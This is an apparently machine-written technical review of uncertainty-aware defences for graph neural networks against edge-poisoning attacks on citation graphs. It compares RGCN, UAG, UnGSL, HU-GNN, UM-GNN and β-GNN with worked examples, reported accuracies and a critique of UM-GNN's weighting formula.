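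$$\mu_i^{\text{new}}=\rho\Big(\sum_j \frac{\alpha_j\odot\mu_j}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}\,W_\mu\Big),\qquad \sigma_i^{\text{new}}=\rho\Big(\sum_j \frac{\alpha_j\odot\alpha_j\odot\sigma_j}{d_id_j}\,W_\sigma\Big),\qquad \alpha_j=e^{-\gamma\sigma_j}$$

Here $\rho$ is a non-linear function, and the sums include node $i$ itself. With $\gamma=1$, the value Zhu and colleagues used, a variance of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.90 and a variance of 1 gives 0.37.

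Suppose the four false neighbours have a variance of 1, while the paper and its true neighbours have a variance of 0.1. The weighted total is $3\times0.90-4\times0.37$, or about 1.2, so the prediction is right. If all seven nodes have a variance of 0.1, the total is −0.90, so the prediction stays wrong.

The second case seems more likely for a false link to an ordinary paper. RGCN computes each node's initial variance from its features, before using any edges, so a false neighbour with ordinary words starts with an ordinary variance. Disagreement between neighbours doesn't raise the variance during averaging either, because the variance of a sum of independent Gaussians doesn't depend on their means. Averaging two neighbours with means +1 and −1, each with variance 0.1, gives a mean of zero and a variance of only 0.05.

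Zhu and colleagues found that the first-layer variances of attacked nodes rose as Nettack changed more of their edges. In their formulas, these variances depend only on the node's features and the learned weights, so the rise must have come from retraining on the poisoned graph. Down-weighting the attacked nodes limits the harm they do to other nodes, but their own predictions improve only if their false neighbours also have high variances.

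RGCN's training also penalises first-layer distributions that depart from a standard normal, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Shanthamallu and colleagues argue that RGCN's success depends heavily on this choice of prior. If the prior pulled every variance close to 1, all neighbours would get a factor of about 0.37, and the defence would no longer down-weight some more than others. They also object to the uncalibrated variances and point out that RGCN ignores epistemic uncertainty, since it uses a single set of learned weights.

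On clean graphs, RGCN was about as accurate as the other models. It scored 82.8% on Cora, compared with 81.5% for a GCN and 83.0% for a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Zhu and colleagues then added random false edges, equal to 10% to 100% of the number of real ones, and retrained each model. RGCN was more accurate than both at every noise level, and GAT's accuracy fell quickly, so learned weights alone offered little protection. On Cora, turning off the variance weights lowered RGCN's accuracy, and the drop was larger when there were more false edges. Setting $\gamma$ too high also lowered accuracy, probably because the defence then blocked real edges as well.

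Their Nettack test covered only nodes with more than ten neighbours, which Ngo and colleagues found hardest to attack. Later results are less favourable. Shanthamallu and colleagues describe RGCN's gains over a GCN as marginal, and Ngo and colleagues found none on Cora or Pubmed in their benchmark. *GJDNet* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that RGCN's accuracy on Cora drops sharply when Nettack changes more than two edges per target.

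### UAG: two kinds of uncertainty, one weight

The Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network (UAG) of Feng and colleagues was an early attempt to use both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It consists of three two-layer GCNs:

1. The first estimates model uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, as the variance of a node's predictions across passes.
2. The second estimates data uncertainty. It predicts a label and a variance for each node, and training pushes the variance towards the node's diversity, which is the number of different labels nearby.
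3. The third classifies the nodes, using the two uncertainties to weight its edges.

The second network relies on the observation that attacks such as DICE raise diversity. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy fell as diversity rose on both clean and attacked graphs. For unlabelled nodes, a second training objective encourages similar predicted distributions among nearby nodes.

UAG turns each uncertainty into a node weight and gives an edge the smaller weight of its two ends:

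$$a_u=e^{-\zeta U_u},\qquad a_{uv}=\min(a_u,a_v)$$

With $\zeta=2$, a node with an uncertainty of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.82, and a node with an uncertainty of 1 gets 0.14. The edge between them gets the smaller weight, 0.14. UAG also takes the smaller weight when it combines the two kinds of uncertainty, so a high estimate of either kind is enough to reduce a node's influence.

The minimum applies to every edge of an uncertain node, including the true ones. Suppose the attacked paper in the running example has an uncertainty of 1 and each of its neighbours has an uncertainty of 0.1. All six links and the paper's link to itself then get a weight of 0.14. The total changes from −1 to −0.14, which is still negative, so the prediction is still wrong. The low weights UAG assigns protect the paper's neighbours from its influence, but they also weaken the two citations that could have helped.

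The result changes if the false neighbours are even more uncertain than their target. If each has an uncertainty of 1.5, each gets a weight of 0.05, and the total becomes $3\times0.14-4\times0.05$, or about +0.2. This could happen, because a false edge disturbs the neighbourhoods at both of its ends. But if a false neighbour has many genuine links, one more edge would hardly affect its uncertainty.

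The strength $\zeta$ isn't fixed. Feng and colleagues set it with

$$\zeta=\alpha\,e^{-\beta R}$$

where $R$ is the gap between the first and third quartiles of all the nodes' uncertainties. They recommend $\alpha=15$ and $\beta=2.5$, so $\zeta=2$ corresponds to an $R$ of about 0.8. The formula is supposed to compensate when an attack shifts the whole scale of uncertainty. It also means that widely spread uncertainties weaken the defence. If $R$ reached 2, $\zeta$ would fall to 0.10, and a node with an uncertainty of 1 would keep 90% of its weight. That didn't happen in the experiment on random false edges, where the weights moved closer to zero as the number of edges grew.

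### What UAG's experiments can support

Feng and colleagues compared UAG with a GCN, GAT and RGCN on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, using 10% of the nodes for training. They plotted accuracy against the share of changed edges but didn't give the values, so the results can be used to rank the methods but not to measure the exact differences between them.

| Attack | UAG | The other models |
|---|---|---|
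| Random false edges | More accurate than the others, though accuracy fell as edges were added | RGCN clearly beat GCN and GAT on Cora and Citeseer |
| DICE | Held up well | GAT and RGCN lost a lot of accuracy |
| Mettack | More accurate than the others | Trends resembled those for the other attacks |

The full version usually did better than versions with only one kind of uncertainty, which suggests that the two estimates carry different information.

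In another experiment, they gave edges fixed weights, without using uncertainty, and found that lower weights preserved more accuracy under attack. Some of UAG's advantage may therefore come from relying less on edges in general, rather than from its uncertainty estimates. Comparing UAG with the best fixed weight would show how much those estimates add.

UAG has a more serious problem as a defence against poisoning. To calculate the diversity values that its second network learns from, Feng and colleagues collected the labelled nodes within two steps of each training node in the clean graph. A defender who has only a poisoned graph would have to count labels there instead, so the attacker's edges would affect the values the network learns. Feng and colleagues also describe UAG as adjusting its weights during inference and don't state whether they retrained the models on the attacked graphs.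 Their results could therefore be for evasion, where the attacker changes the graph after training, rather than poisoning.

Diversity is also a coarse measure when labels are scarce. If ten papers lie within two steps of a node and each has a 10% chance of being labelled, the chance that at least two are labelled is only 26%. With fewer than two labels, there is no disagreement to count.

### UnGSL: influence that runs one way

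UAG's minimum treats the two directions of an edge alike, although an uncertain paper may benefit from a confident neighbour that would gain nothing in return. Han and colleagues separate the directions in their 2025 method, UnGSL. It is an addition to graph structure learning, a family of methods that learn new edge weights while training the GNN, typically giving higher weights to nodes with similar vectors. If $S_{ij}$ is the learned weight of the message from node $j$ to node $i$, UnGSL changes it to

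$$\hat S_{ij}=S_{ij}\,\psi\big(e^{-u_j}-\varepsilon_i\big),\qquad \psi(x)=\begin{cases}\tau\,/(1+e^{-x}) & x\ge0\\ \beta & x<0\end{cases}$$

Here $u_j$ is the sender's predictive entropy, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the receiver's threshold, which the model learns. Han and colleagues train the structure-learning method once to obtain $u_j$, then train it again with UnGSL. They set $\tau=2$ and tune $\beta$ between 0.001 and 1.

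Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A sender whose prediction is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.39 and a confidence $e^{-u_j}$ of 0.67, so UnGSL multiplies its message by 1.09. A sender whose prediction is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) has a confidence of 0.34, which is below the threshold, so UnGSL multiplies its message by 0.1. If the two senders are papers that cite each other and have the same threshold, the confident paper influences the uncertain one much more than the reverse.

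In the running example, this helps the attacked paper keep its true neighbours' messages. But a false neighbour that clearly belongs to another topic also has low entropy, so UnGSL slightly strengthens its message. Any protection against such a neighbour has to come from the similarity weights in $S$, which can detect neighbours that don't match the paper, because uncertainty only detects ambiguous ones.

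Han and colleagues added UnGSL to six structure-learning methods and report an average relative accuracy gain of 2.07%, but the gains vary a lot. With GRCN, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 85.8% on Cora and from 44.3% to 52.5% on Roman-empire, a heterophilous graph. Fixing the share of neighbours that count as uncertain, instead of learning a threshold for each node, removed almost all of the gain on Roman-empire. Forcing the two directions of each edge to have equal weight made little difference there but removed most of the gain on Cora.

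Setting $\beta$ to zero deletes messages from uncertain neighbours. Every positive value tested did better than zero, so these neighbours still carried useful information. This is direct evidence for down-weighting over deletion, although the graphs had not been attacked.

For a test of robustness, they added random edges to Cora. IDGL is one of the six methods:

| Random edges added | IDGL | IDGL with UnGSL |
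|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.9% |
| 20% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 40% | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| 60% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| 80% | 73.1% | 75.3% |

At the highest level of random edge noise, IDGL lost 11.4 points without UnGSL and 9.6 with it, so UnGSL prevented about a sixth of the damage. Random edges are a much milder test than Mettack. UnGSL can run on large graphs. On OGB-arXiv, IDGL took 113 seconds to train with UnGSL and 105 without it.

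### HU-GNN: recomputing uncertainty in every layer

UnGSL measures each node's entropy once, before the final training, and keeps it fixed. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network*, recompute uncertainty in every layer. Their model, HU-GNN, gives the message from $j$ to $i$ the weight

$$m_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}\,e^{-u_j}}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}e^{s_{ik}}\,e^{-u_k}}$$

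where $s_{ij}$ is a learned score based on the features of both nodes. The uncertainty $u_j$ depends on the average squared distance between node $j$'s vector and its neighbours' vectors, so HU-GNN does register disagreement, unlike RGCN's variance formula.

The uncertainty starts as one minus the highest class probability from a classifier that uses only features, not edges, so false edges can't corrupt it. In the paper's pseudocode, however, the first layer replaces this starting value before calculating any weights, so it isn't clear what the starting value contributes.

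Choi and colleagues suggest keeping $u$ between 0 and 1. The factor $e^{-u}$ then lies between 0.37 and 1, so uncertainty alone can make one neighbour count at most 2.7 times as much as another. If the four false neighbours have the maximum uncertainty and the two true ones have none, the factor gives the true neighbours a total weight of 2 and the false ones 1.47. Six false neighbours would have a total weight of 2.2 and outweigh the true ones, so the learned score $s_{ij}$ would have to reduce their influence further.

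HU-GNN can also help an attacked paper that looks more uncertain than its false neighbours, by giving it information from papers it has no link to. The model sorts nodes into communities by their vectors and builds one summary vector for the entire graph. Each node's final vector is a weighted mixture of its own vector, its community's and the graph's, with less weight on the more uncertain ones. If a paper has an uncertainty of 0.9 and its community has 0.2, the community's vector counts about twice as much as the paper's own, leaving aside the similarity scores. This helps only if the false edges haven't already moved the paper into the wrong community, since HU-GNN assigns communities after averaging over neighbours.

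On clean graphs, HU-GNN reached 84.9% accuracy on Cora, against 83.6% for UnGSL and 81.5% for a GCN. It also led on Citeseer, Pubmed, Chameleon and Squirrel. On Actor, a heterophilous network of film actors, HU-GNN scored 27.6% and a model that used only node features scored 27.9%, so uncertainty weighting didn't make the edges useful there.

Choi and colleagues also give a theorem for heterophilous graphs, in which most direct neighbours are misleading but nodes two steps away are informative. They assume that the model gives the misleading neighbours high uncertainty, but it may not if those neighbours are easy to classify.

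### Giving each edge its own probability

Node-level scores can't separate a paper's true citations from its false ones when the papers at the other ends look equally certain. Methods that treat the graph as uncertain avoid this by giving each edge its own probability. Elinas, Bonilla and Tiao (2019), in *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data*, start from a prior distribution over graphs and learn the edge probabilities together with the GCN's weights. They replace the yes-or-no choice of whether to include an edge with a continuous value between 0 and 1, so that gradients can pass through it during training.

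If the method learned a probability of 0.9 for each true edge in the running example and 0.2 for each false one, the average total would be $1+2\times0.9-4\times0.2=2.0$, so the prediction would be right even though the paper itself was uncertain.

The hard part is learning the edge probabilities. If the prior gives every recorded edge the same high probability, only the features and a small number of labels can separate true edges from false ones. *Bayesian Neighborhood Adaptation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Elinas and colleagues' method improves performance under attacks on the graph. It also describes BBGDC, a 2020 method that treats both the edges and the network's internal channels as random.

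### Entropy Defense: pruning edges and adding new ones

In *Entropy defense-by-restore*, Lai and Zhou (2025) compare the shapes of two nodes' neighbourhoods using relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Their method, Entropy Defense, doesn't measure a model's uncertainty, despite its name. They present it as protection for weather-monitoring networks but test it on citation networks.

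The method extends GNNGuard, the benchmark's most successful defence on citation networks, in several steps:

1. For each node, list its own number of neighbours and those of its neighbours, sort the numbers, and divide them by their total. A node with four neighbours, which have 5, 4, 3 and 1 neighbours themselves, gets the profile (5, 4, 4, 3, 1)/17.
2. Compare the profiles $p_i$ and $p_j$ of every two nodes, using as many entries as the shorter profile has: $r_{ij}=\sum_k (p_{ik}-p_{jk})\ln(p_{ik}/p_{jk})$. Rescale the result into a structural similarity between 0 and 1.
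3. Add up each node's structural similarity to its neighbours, and add new edges to the nodes with the lowest totals.
4. Weight each remaining message by the similarity of the two nodes' features. Remove the edge if a score based on those weights and the structural similarity are both below their thresholds.
5. Carry part of each edge's weight over from one layer to the next, so that the graph doesn't change abruptly.

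Step 3 mostly selects nodes with few neighbours, because the similarities are added rather than averaged. A node with one perfectly similar neighbour has a total of 1, whereas a node with ten moderately similar ones might have a total of 5. Poorly connected nodes are the easiest targets, so it makes sense to protect them. The new edges are less certain to help, because structural similarity is weak evidence that two papers should be connected. Papers on different topics can have identical neighbour counts. Because of the "both" in step 4, a false edge between papers with different words also survives, though with a reduced weight, if their neighbourhoods have similar shapes.

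Lai and Zhou attacked 40 nodes with Nettack, changing as many edges per target as it had neighbours. These are the accuracies on the targets for a GCN:

| Graph | No defence | GNNGuard | Entropy Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.0% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| Citeseer | 17.9% | 74.6% | 77.0% |
| Cora-ML | 11.0% | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| OGB-arXiv | 24.5% | 43.5% | 49.4% |

GNNGuard provides most of the protection, and the further gain on Cora is one or two targets out of 40. With two other types of GNN, GNNGuard did better than Entropy Defense on Citeseer. The OGB-arXiv results suggest that GNNGuard also helps on a large graph, though much less than on the small ones.

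Lai and Zhou report that the GCN's accuracy on Citeseer is 73.2% with no attack and 77.0% when it is attacked and defended with Entropy Defense. But they targeted only nodes that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy on those nodes before the attack should have been close to 100%. The 73.2% is probably the accuracy over all test nodes. If so, Entropy Defense didn't improve on the clean model, and about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

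To test whether the added edges help, Lai and Zhou attacked 30 nodes with Nettack and then removed one more edge from each at random. On Cora, Entropy Defense correctly classified 71.0% of the nodes with one or two neighbours, compared with 61.0% for GNNGuard. Its lead was about 4 points on Citeseer and 1 point on Cora-ML. For nodes with more than two neighbours, GNNGuard did slightly better on Cora-ML, so the benefit of repairing the graph seems to depend on the dataset.

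### Similarity without uncertainty

In 2026, Ma and colleagues tested a simpler defence that does not use uncertainty. They measured the cosine similarity between the language-model vectors of the two nodes joined by each edge, and deleted edges whose similarity was below a threshold. Under untargeted attacks on edges, this significantly raised a GCN's accuracy on Pubmed and on their graph of recent arXiv papers. In some cases, the GCN did better than one trained on the clean graph, perhaps because the filter also removed genuine citations that were uninformative.

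This similarity filter can catch a false neighbour that uncertainty weights miss, namely a paper on the wrong topic that the model classifies with confidence. It can also mistake a genuine citation between papers with different vocabularies for a false one. On heterophilous graphs, most edges may look suspicious in this way, and GNNGuard's similarity rule removed every edge from Chameleon. A node's uncertainty might help a defender decide which dissimilar edges to keep, but the gains from UnGSL suggest that the benefit would be modest.

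## Can a second model learn only the trustworthy predictions?

RGCN, UAG and the other defences described so far change how a GNN averages over neighbours, so any false edge they fail to suppress still affects the final prediction. Shanthamallu and colleagues' Uncertainty-Matching GNN (UM-GNN) leaves the averaging alone and trains a second model, which reads only node features, to imitate the GNN's predictions. This kind of imitation is called distillation, and the second model, called the student, makes the final predictions.

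The student is supposed to learn more from the GNN's confident predictions than from its uncertain ones. But the weighting formula printed in the paper gives more weight to the uncertain ones, so it is hard to tell what the paper's good results are evidence for.

### How UM-GNN trains two models together

The GNN is a GCN with two layers. The student is an ordinary neural network with layers of 32 and 16 units, followed by one output per topic. Both train on the poisoned dataset at the same time, as follows:

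1. The GCN classifies every paper $T$ times with Monte Carlo dropout.
2. UM-GNN averages the $T$ sets of raw class scores, turns the average into probabilities, and computes their entropy $U_i$ for each paper $i$.
3. It converts the entropies into weights $w_i$, which add up to 1 over all the papers.
4. It measures how far the student's prediction for each paper is from the GCN's, and multiplies the difference by $w_i$.
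5. It updates the models to reduce the total loss.

After training, only the student classifies papers. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}+0.3\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)+0.001\,\mathcal L_{\text{smooth}}$$

where $p_i$ is the GCN's prediction for paper $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's. The first term measures the GCN's errors on the labelled papers. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two predictions agree. If the GCN predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), a student that predicts (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) has a divergence of 0.04, and one that predicts (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) has a divergence of 0.55.

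The third term pushes the student towards giving every topic the same probability. It is meant to counter any overconfidence that poisoning may cause in the GCN, but its weight of 0.001 is too small to have much effect. If the second and third terms are both averages over papers, a student that fits them perfectly outputs a mix of 99.7% the GCN's prediction and 0.3% the uniform one. If the GCN gives a wrong topic a probability of 1, the student would still give it about 0.997.

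In step 2, UM-GNN averages the raw scores before it computes probabilities, so one extreme pass can hide a disagreement. Suppose there are two topics, and two passes give a paper scores of (10, 0) and (0, 2). The first pass gives the first topic a probability of almost 100%, and the second gives the other topic 88%. Averaging these probabilities would leave the first topic with 56% and an entropy of 0.69, close to the maximum. Averaging the scores instead gives (5, 1), which puts the first topic at 98% with an entropy of 0.09, so the GCN's prediction for the paper looks certain even though the passes disagree.

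The loss also has no term that compares the student's predictions with the true labels. The 140 labels in Cora reach the student only through the GCN's predictions, so if those predictions are badly wrong, the student has no other source of correct answers. An ordinary feature-only model trained directly on those labels doesn't have this problem.

Shanthamallu and colleagues write that they don't use the student to regularise the GCN. But under the printed loss, training adjusts both models' weights to reduce all three terms, so the second term would also pull the GCN towards the student. The paper omits the code detail that determines whether this happened.

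### Why the student can do better than the GCN

A student model that learns from a poisoned GCN can make fewer mistakes than the GCN, because the student has to give papers with the same words the same prediction, even if their citations differ.

Suppose ten papers have identical words and the same true topic. The GCN gives that topic a probability of 0.9 for eight of them, but only 0.1 for the other two, which an attacker has linked to papers on another topic. With equal weights, the student that minimises the total divergence predicts the average, $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. It classifies all ten correctly, including the two that the GCN got wrong.

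With two topics, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) has the same entropy as one of (0.1, 0.9), so weighting by uncertainty gives all ten papers the same weight. The eight clean papers outweigh the two attacked ones only because there are more of them.

A student can outperform its GNN on ordinary data too. In *Quantifying the Knowledge in GNNs for Reliable Distillation into MLPs*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used distillation to make predictions faster, not to resist attacks. Their method gives the student extra training on nodes whose entropy stays stable under added noise, a different test of reliability from low entropy. Averaged over seven datasets and three types of GNN, the students did 2.16% better than their GNNs. UM-GNN's student might therefore have some advantage before any attack. But Shanthamallu and colleagues report that its lead over the GCN grew as they added more false edges,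 in training runs on Citeseer with random edges and on Pubmed with DICE.

The student is protected only if it imitates the GCN imperfectly. It trains on the GCN's predictions for every paper, including the test papers, and on Cora its first layer alone has about 46,000 parameters. A network of that size might be able to memorise all 2,708 predictions. If it did, every divergence would be zero, the weights $w_i$ would make no difference, and the student would repeat all of the GCN's mistakes.

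The method also needs informative features. For graphs without them, such as the network of political blogs, Shanthamallu and colleagues suggest using a second GNN as the student in future work, but that student would also take the false edges as input.

### The printed formula favours uncertain papers

The weights in step 3 come from equation 6 of the paper:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha_j}},\qquad \alpha_i=\log\frac{1}{1+U_i}$$

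The logarithm of $1/(1+U_i)$ is $-\log(1+U_i)$, so $-\alpha_i$ is $\log(1+U_i)$ and the exponential turns it back into $1+U_i$. The formula therefore simplifies to

$$w_i=\frac{1+U_i}{\sum_j (1+U_j)}$$

and a paper's weight rises with its uncertainty. For two papers with entropies of 0.1 and 1.5, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69. The text directly below the equation describes the opposite, with more attention for papers that have low uncertainty. That would take a weight proportional to $1/(1+U_i)$, which gives 0.69 to the first paper and 0.31 to the second.

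This could easily be a typo. The formula inverts $1+U_i$ with the fraction and again with the minus sign in the exponent, and removing either inversion produces the intended weights. But the same equation appears in the 2020 preprint, the 2021 AAAI conference version, and the first author's dissertation (Shanthamallu (2021), *Representation Learning for Graph Structured Data using Deep Neural Networks*). No erratum, public code or independent replication seems to exist, so the formula that produced the results is unknown.

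The direction of the divergence is also uncertain. The dissertation says it uses the divergence function from the software library PyTorch, which takes the target as its second argument, but the equation lists the GCN's prediction first and the student's second. If the equation is read as code, it would measure $\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p_i)$, and a student that fits several conflicting predictions would no longer settle on their plain average.

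Even the corrected weights reduce the influence of uncertain papers only mildly. With seven topics, entropy can't exceed $\log 7\approx1.95$, so the least certain paper in Cora keeps at least a third of the weight of the most certain one. On Pubmed, with three topics, it keeps almost half. If $U$ were the entropy, a weight of $e^{-U}$, which Choi and colleagues use for neighbours in HU-GNN, could reduce a paper's weight by a factor of up to seven on Cora and three on Pubmed.

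The weights can still matter when the vote is close. Take ten papers with the same words again, but suppose the attacker has reached seven of them. The GCN gives the correct topic 0.3 for those seven, with an entropy of 0.61, and 0.9 for the other three, with an entropy of 0.33. The student then gives the correct topic these probabilities:

| Weights | Probability of the correct topic | Prediction |
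|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.48 | Wrong |
| Corrected, $1/(1+U)$ | 0.51 | Right |
| As printed, $1+U$ | 0.46 | Wrong |

I.e. the corrected formula rescues this prediction, but only just, and the gap between the best and worst rows is five points.

Shanthamallu and colleagues don't report a comparison with equal weights, which would show whether the uncertainty weights help. If they ran the formula as printed, UM-GNN beat its rivals while favouring uncertain papers, so its advantage came from distillation. If they ran the corrected formula, the uncertainty weights may have helped, but nobody can tell how much without that comparison.

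### What UM-GNN achieved against each attack

Shanthamallu and colleagues compared UM-GNN with a GCN, GAT and RGCN on the three citation networks, using the standard splits. For each global attack, they made 20 poisoned graphs at every budget. They ran Mettack, PGD and FGA only on Cora and Citeseer because they had no implementation efficient enough for Pubmed.

| Attack | Changed edges | UM-GNN's reported advantage |
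|---|---|---|
| Random false edges | 10% to 100% | About 5 to 10 points of accuracy |
| DICE | 10% to 100% | Up to about 15 points |
| Mettack | 1% to 10% | 3 to 5 points |
| PGD | 1% to 10% | 1 to 2 points |
| FGA, Cora targets | One per neighbour | Error of 0.21, against 0.78 for a GCN |
| FGA, Citeseer targets | One per neighbour | Error of 0.23, against 0.73 for a GCN |

UM-GNN's accuracy also varied less between poisoned graphs than the other models' did, which Shanthamallu and colleagues consider the more interesting result for PGD. Of the other three models, GAT did best under Mettack, but its results varied a lot and it was the most sensitive to random edges.

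The advantage shrinks as the attacks get more sophisticated, but the attacks' budgets differ too. Perturbing ten per cent of edges does less damage than perturbing a hundred per cent would, so a defence has less to recover.

The 15-point gain comes from Citeseer, where DICE made as many changes as the graph had edges. DICE splits its changes about evenly between deletions and additions, so it removed about half the original edges and added about as many false ones. At least half of the resulting edges therefore joined papers on different topics. Shanthamallu and colleagues take the result as evidence that UM-GNN can infer the graph's true communities. A simpler explanation is that the student doesn't average over neighbours, which on a graph like this hurts accuracy more than it helps.

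For such a graph, UM-GNN should be compared with the feature-only model, which scores 46.5% on Citeseer. The AAAI version lists this model's accuracies, which the preprint omits, but describes them as trivial and doesn't include the model among the baselines. If DICE had reduced the best rival's accuracy on Citeseer to 40%, a 15-point lead would put UM-GNN at 55%, comfortably above the feature-only model. But if the rival had fallen to 30%, UM-GNN would score 45%, which is worse than using no graph.

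UM-GNN isn't guaranteed to do better than the feature-only model, because its student learns from the GCN's predictions instead of the labels. An obvious addition would be a loss term that compares the student's predictions with the known labels.

The FGA results look the most impressive but need the most careful interpretation. The 100 targets on each graph were papers that a GCN had classified correctly. Of these, 25 had the largest margins, 25 had the smallest and 50 were chosen at random. The GCN's error on the targets was therefore zero before the attack, and FGA raised it to 0.78 on Cora. The study doesn't report UM-GNN's error on the same targets before the attack. FGA attacks one paper at a time, and one bad prediction among Cora's 2,708 can hardly change what the student learns, so UM-GNN may have misclassified most of those 21 papers even without the attack.

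Still, UM-GNN probably did better here than a plain feature-only model would have. A GCN classifies 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly and a feature-only model 55.1%, so the feature-only model must misclassify at least 26.4 of every 81.5 papers that the GCN gets right, or 32%. The same calculation for Citeseer gives 34%. These minimums apply to papers chosen at random, and half of the FGA targets were chosen by margin, so the comparison is rough. But UM-GNN's errors of 21% and 23% suggest that the student learned something useful from the GCN that it couldn't have learned from 140 labels. The students in Wu and colleagues' experiments improved on ordinary feature-only models by 12.62% on average, which also suggests that students learn from the GCN.

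### Immune to false edges after training, but not to false words

Shanthamallu and colleagues call UM-GNN immune to evasion attacks by design. An attacker who adds edges after training can't affect the student, because it doesn't take edges as input. This immunity adds little in the transductive setting, where saving the clean graph already defeats such an attack. It would be more useful in the inductive setting, where the student could classify new papers before anyone had cited them, but Shanthamallu and colleagues leave that setting to future work.

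The immunity doesn't extend to changes in features, which fool the student more easily than a GCN. In the plain-average example, a paper and its two true neighbours all have scores of +1. If an attacker rewrites the paper so that its score becomes −1, the GCN's average is $(-1+1+1)/3=+0.33$ and its prediction stays right. The student uses only the paper's words, so its score is −1 and its prediction flips.

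This is a known weakness in work on distillation. *Diffusion-Assisted Distillation for Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning with MLPs* (2025) tests students on Cora and Pubmed by mixing random noise into the features and, separately, by changing each feature slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The paper's method withstood both better than earlier distillation methods, and with random noise it also beat the GNN it had learned from. *NOSMOG* (2022) perturbs the features during training so that the student learns to tolerate errors in them. A defender could add either technique to UM-GNN. However, NOSMOG also gives its student information about each node's position in the graph, which would let false edges affect the input again.

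Poisoned edges can still reach UM-GNN through training, and nobody seems to have designed an attack to exploit this. Shanthamallu and colleagues used the open-source DeepRobust library's implementations of Mettack, PGD and FGA, which optimise edges against an ordinary GCN without accounting for a student. They describe PGD as effectively a white-box attack because the attacker's model has the same architecture as UM-GNN's GCN. But the attacker didn't have that GCN's parameters, and the GCN doesn't make the final predictions.

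An attacker who knew about the student would choose edges differently. To change the student's prediction for one paper, he would have to corrupt the GCN's predictions for many papers with similar words, as in the example where he reached seven papers out of ten. He would also want the GCN to be confident about the wrong topic, so that the corrected weights didn't reduce the effect. This would take more edges than FGA uses on a single target. A global attacker, who wants to corrupt many predictions anyway, might need few extra edges.

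### β-GNN: learning how far to trust the graph

UM-GNN discards the GNN after training even if the graph turns out to be clean. Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *β-GNN*, keep both models and learn how much each should count:

$$\hat y=\beta\,\hat y_{\text{GNN}}+(1-\beta)\,\hat y_{\text{features}}$$

Training adjusts $\beta$ along with both models' weights. Suppose there are only two topics, and the GNN gives a paper's correct topic a probability of 0.2 while the feature-only model gives it 0.7. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the combined probability from 0.45 to 0.55, which makes the prediction correct.

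The gradient for $\beta$ contains the difference between the two models' outputs, so $\beta$ changes only in response to labelled papers on which they disagree. It therefore measures which model fits the labelled papers better. If the GNN learns to fit those papers well despite the false edges, $\beta$ could stay high while the GNN does badly on the other papers.

Aslan and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes and reported the feature-only model's accuracy alongside the other models', which makes their results much easier to judge than UM-GNN's. These are the results with a GCN as the GNN. Accuracy under Nettack covers only the targeted papers.

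| Graph and attack | Features only | GCN | β-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, clean | 62.3% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Cora, Mettack at 20% | 63.3% | 58.7% | 68.6% |
| Cora, Nettack with 5 edges | 60.2% | 52.8% | 64.0% |
| Pubmed, clean | 84.4% | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| Pubmed, Mettack at 20% | 84.3% | 77.2% | 86.3% |
| Pubmed, Nettack with 5 edges | 85.8% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| Chameleon, Mettack at 20% | 48.3% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
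| Squirrel, Mettack at 20% | 33.8% | 42.7% | 43.0% |

On Cora, β-GNN does better under attack than either of the models it combines, and it loses almost nothing on the clean graph. Its largest gain over a GCN in the experiments is 14.25 points, for Nettack on Pubmed, but the feature-only model, which ignores the citations, does another 2.6 points better there. On Chameleon and Squirrel, the two heterophilous graphs, β-GNN adds about a point or less.

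The feature-only accuracies are well above the 55.1% and 71.4% in UM-GNN's setting because there are more labels here. Ten per cent of Pubmed is about 1,970 papers, compared with 60 in the standard split. With that many labels, the citations on the clean graph add less than three points to accuracy.

Aslan and colleagues also compared β-GNN with four other defences, and β-GNN had the highest accuracy on all four poisoned graphs under both attacks. For this comparison they built β-GNN on GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give information from each distance in the graph. GPRGNN is already fairly robust. Under Mettack on Pubmed, it scored 86.7% without any defence and 86.8% as part of β-GNN. On Cora, β-GNN scored 74.8%, barely ahead of GCN-Jaccard's 74.1%, and only 68.6% when built on a GCN. RGCN scored 57.7%, slightly below an undefended GCN. The comparison didn't include UM-GNN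 or GNNGuard.

β-GNN is cheap to run, at least. Its cost grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges, whereas three of the four rivals ran out of memory on Pubmed.

Aslan and colleagues also propose using $\beta$ as a warning signal, since a low value should mean that the graph is less reliable. In most of their experiments, $\beta$ followed different paths during training on clean and poisoned graphs. The exception was GAT under Nettack on Pubmed, where the paths overlapped even though β-GNN raised accuracy from 71.7% to 84.3%. In practice, a defender with one possibly poisoned graph has no clean graph to compare it with, and a low $\beta$ could just mean that the graph is heterophilous.

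β-GNN applies a single $\beta$ to every node, so it can't reduce the influence of the edges around one attacked paper without doing the same everywhere. UM-GNN has a separate weight for each paper, but uses it only in training. β-GNN also uses the edges when it makes predictions, so, unlike UM-GNN, it can be affected by edges that an attacker adds later.

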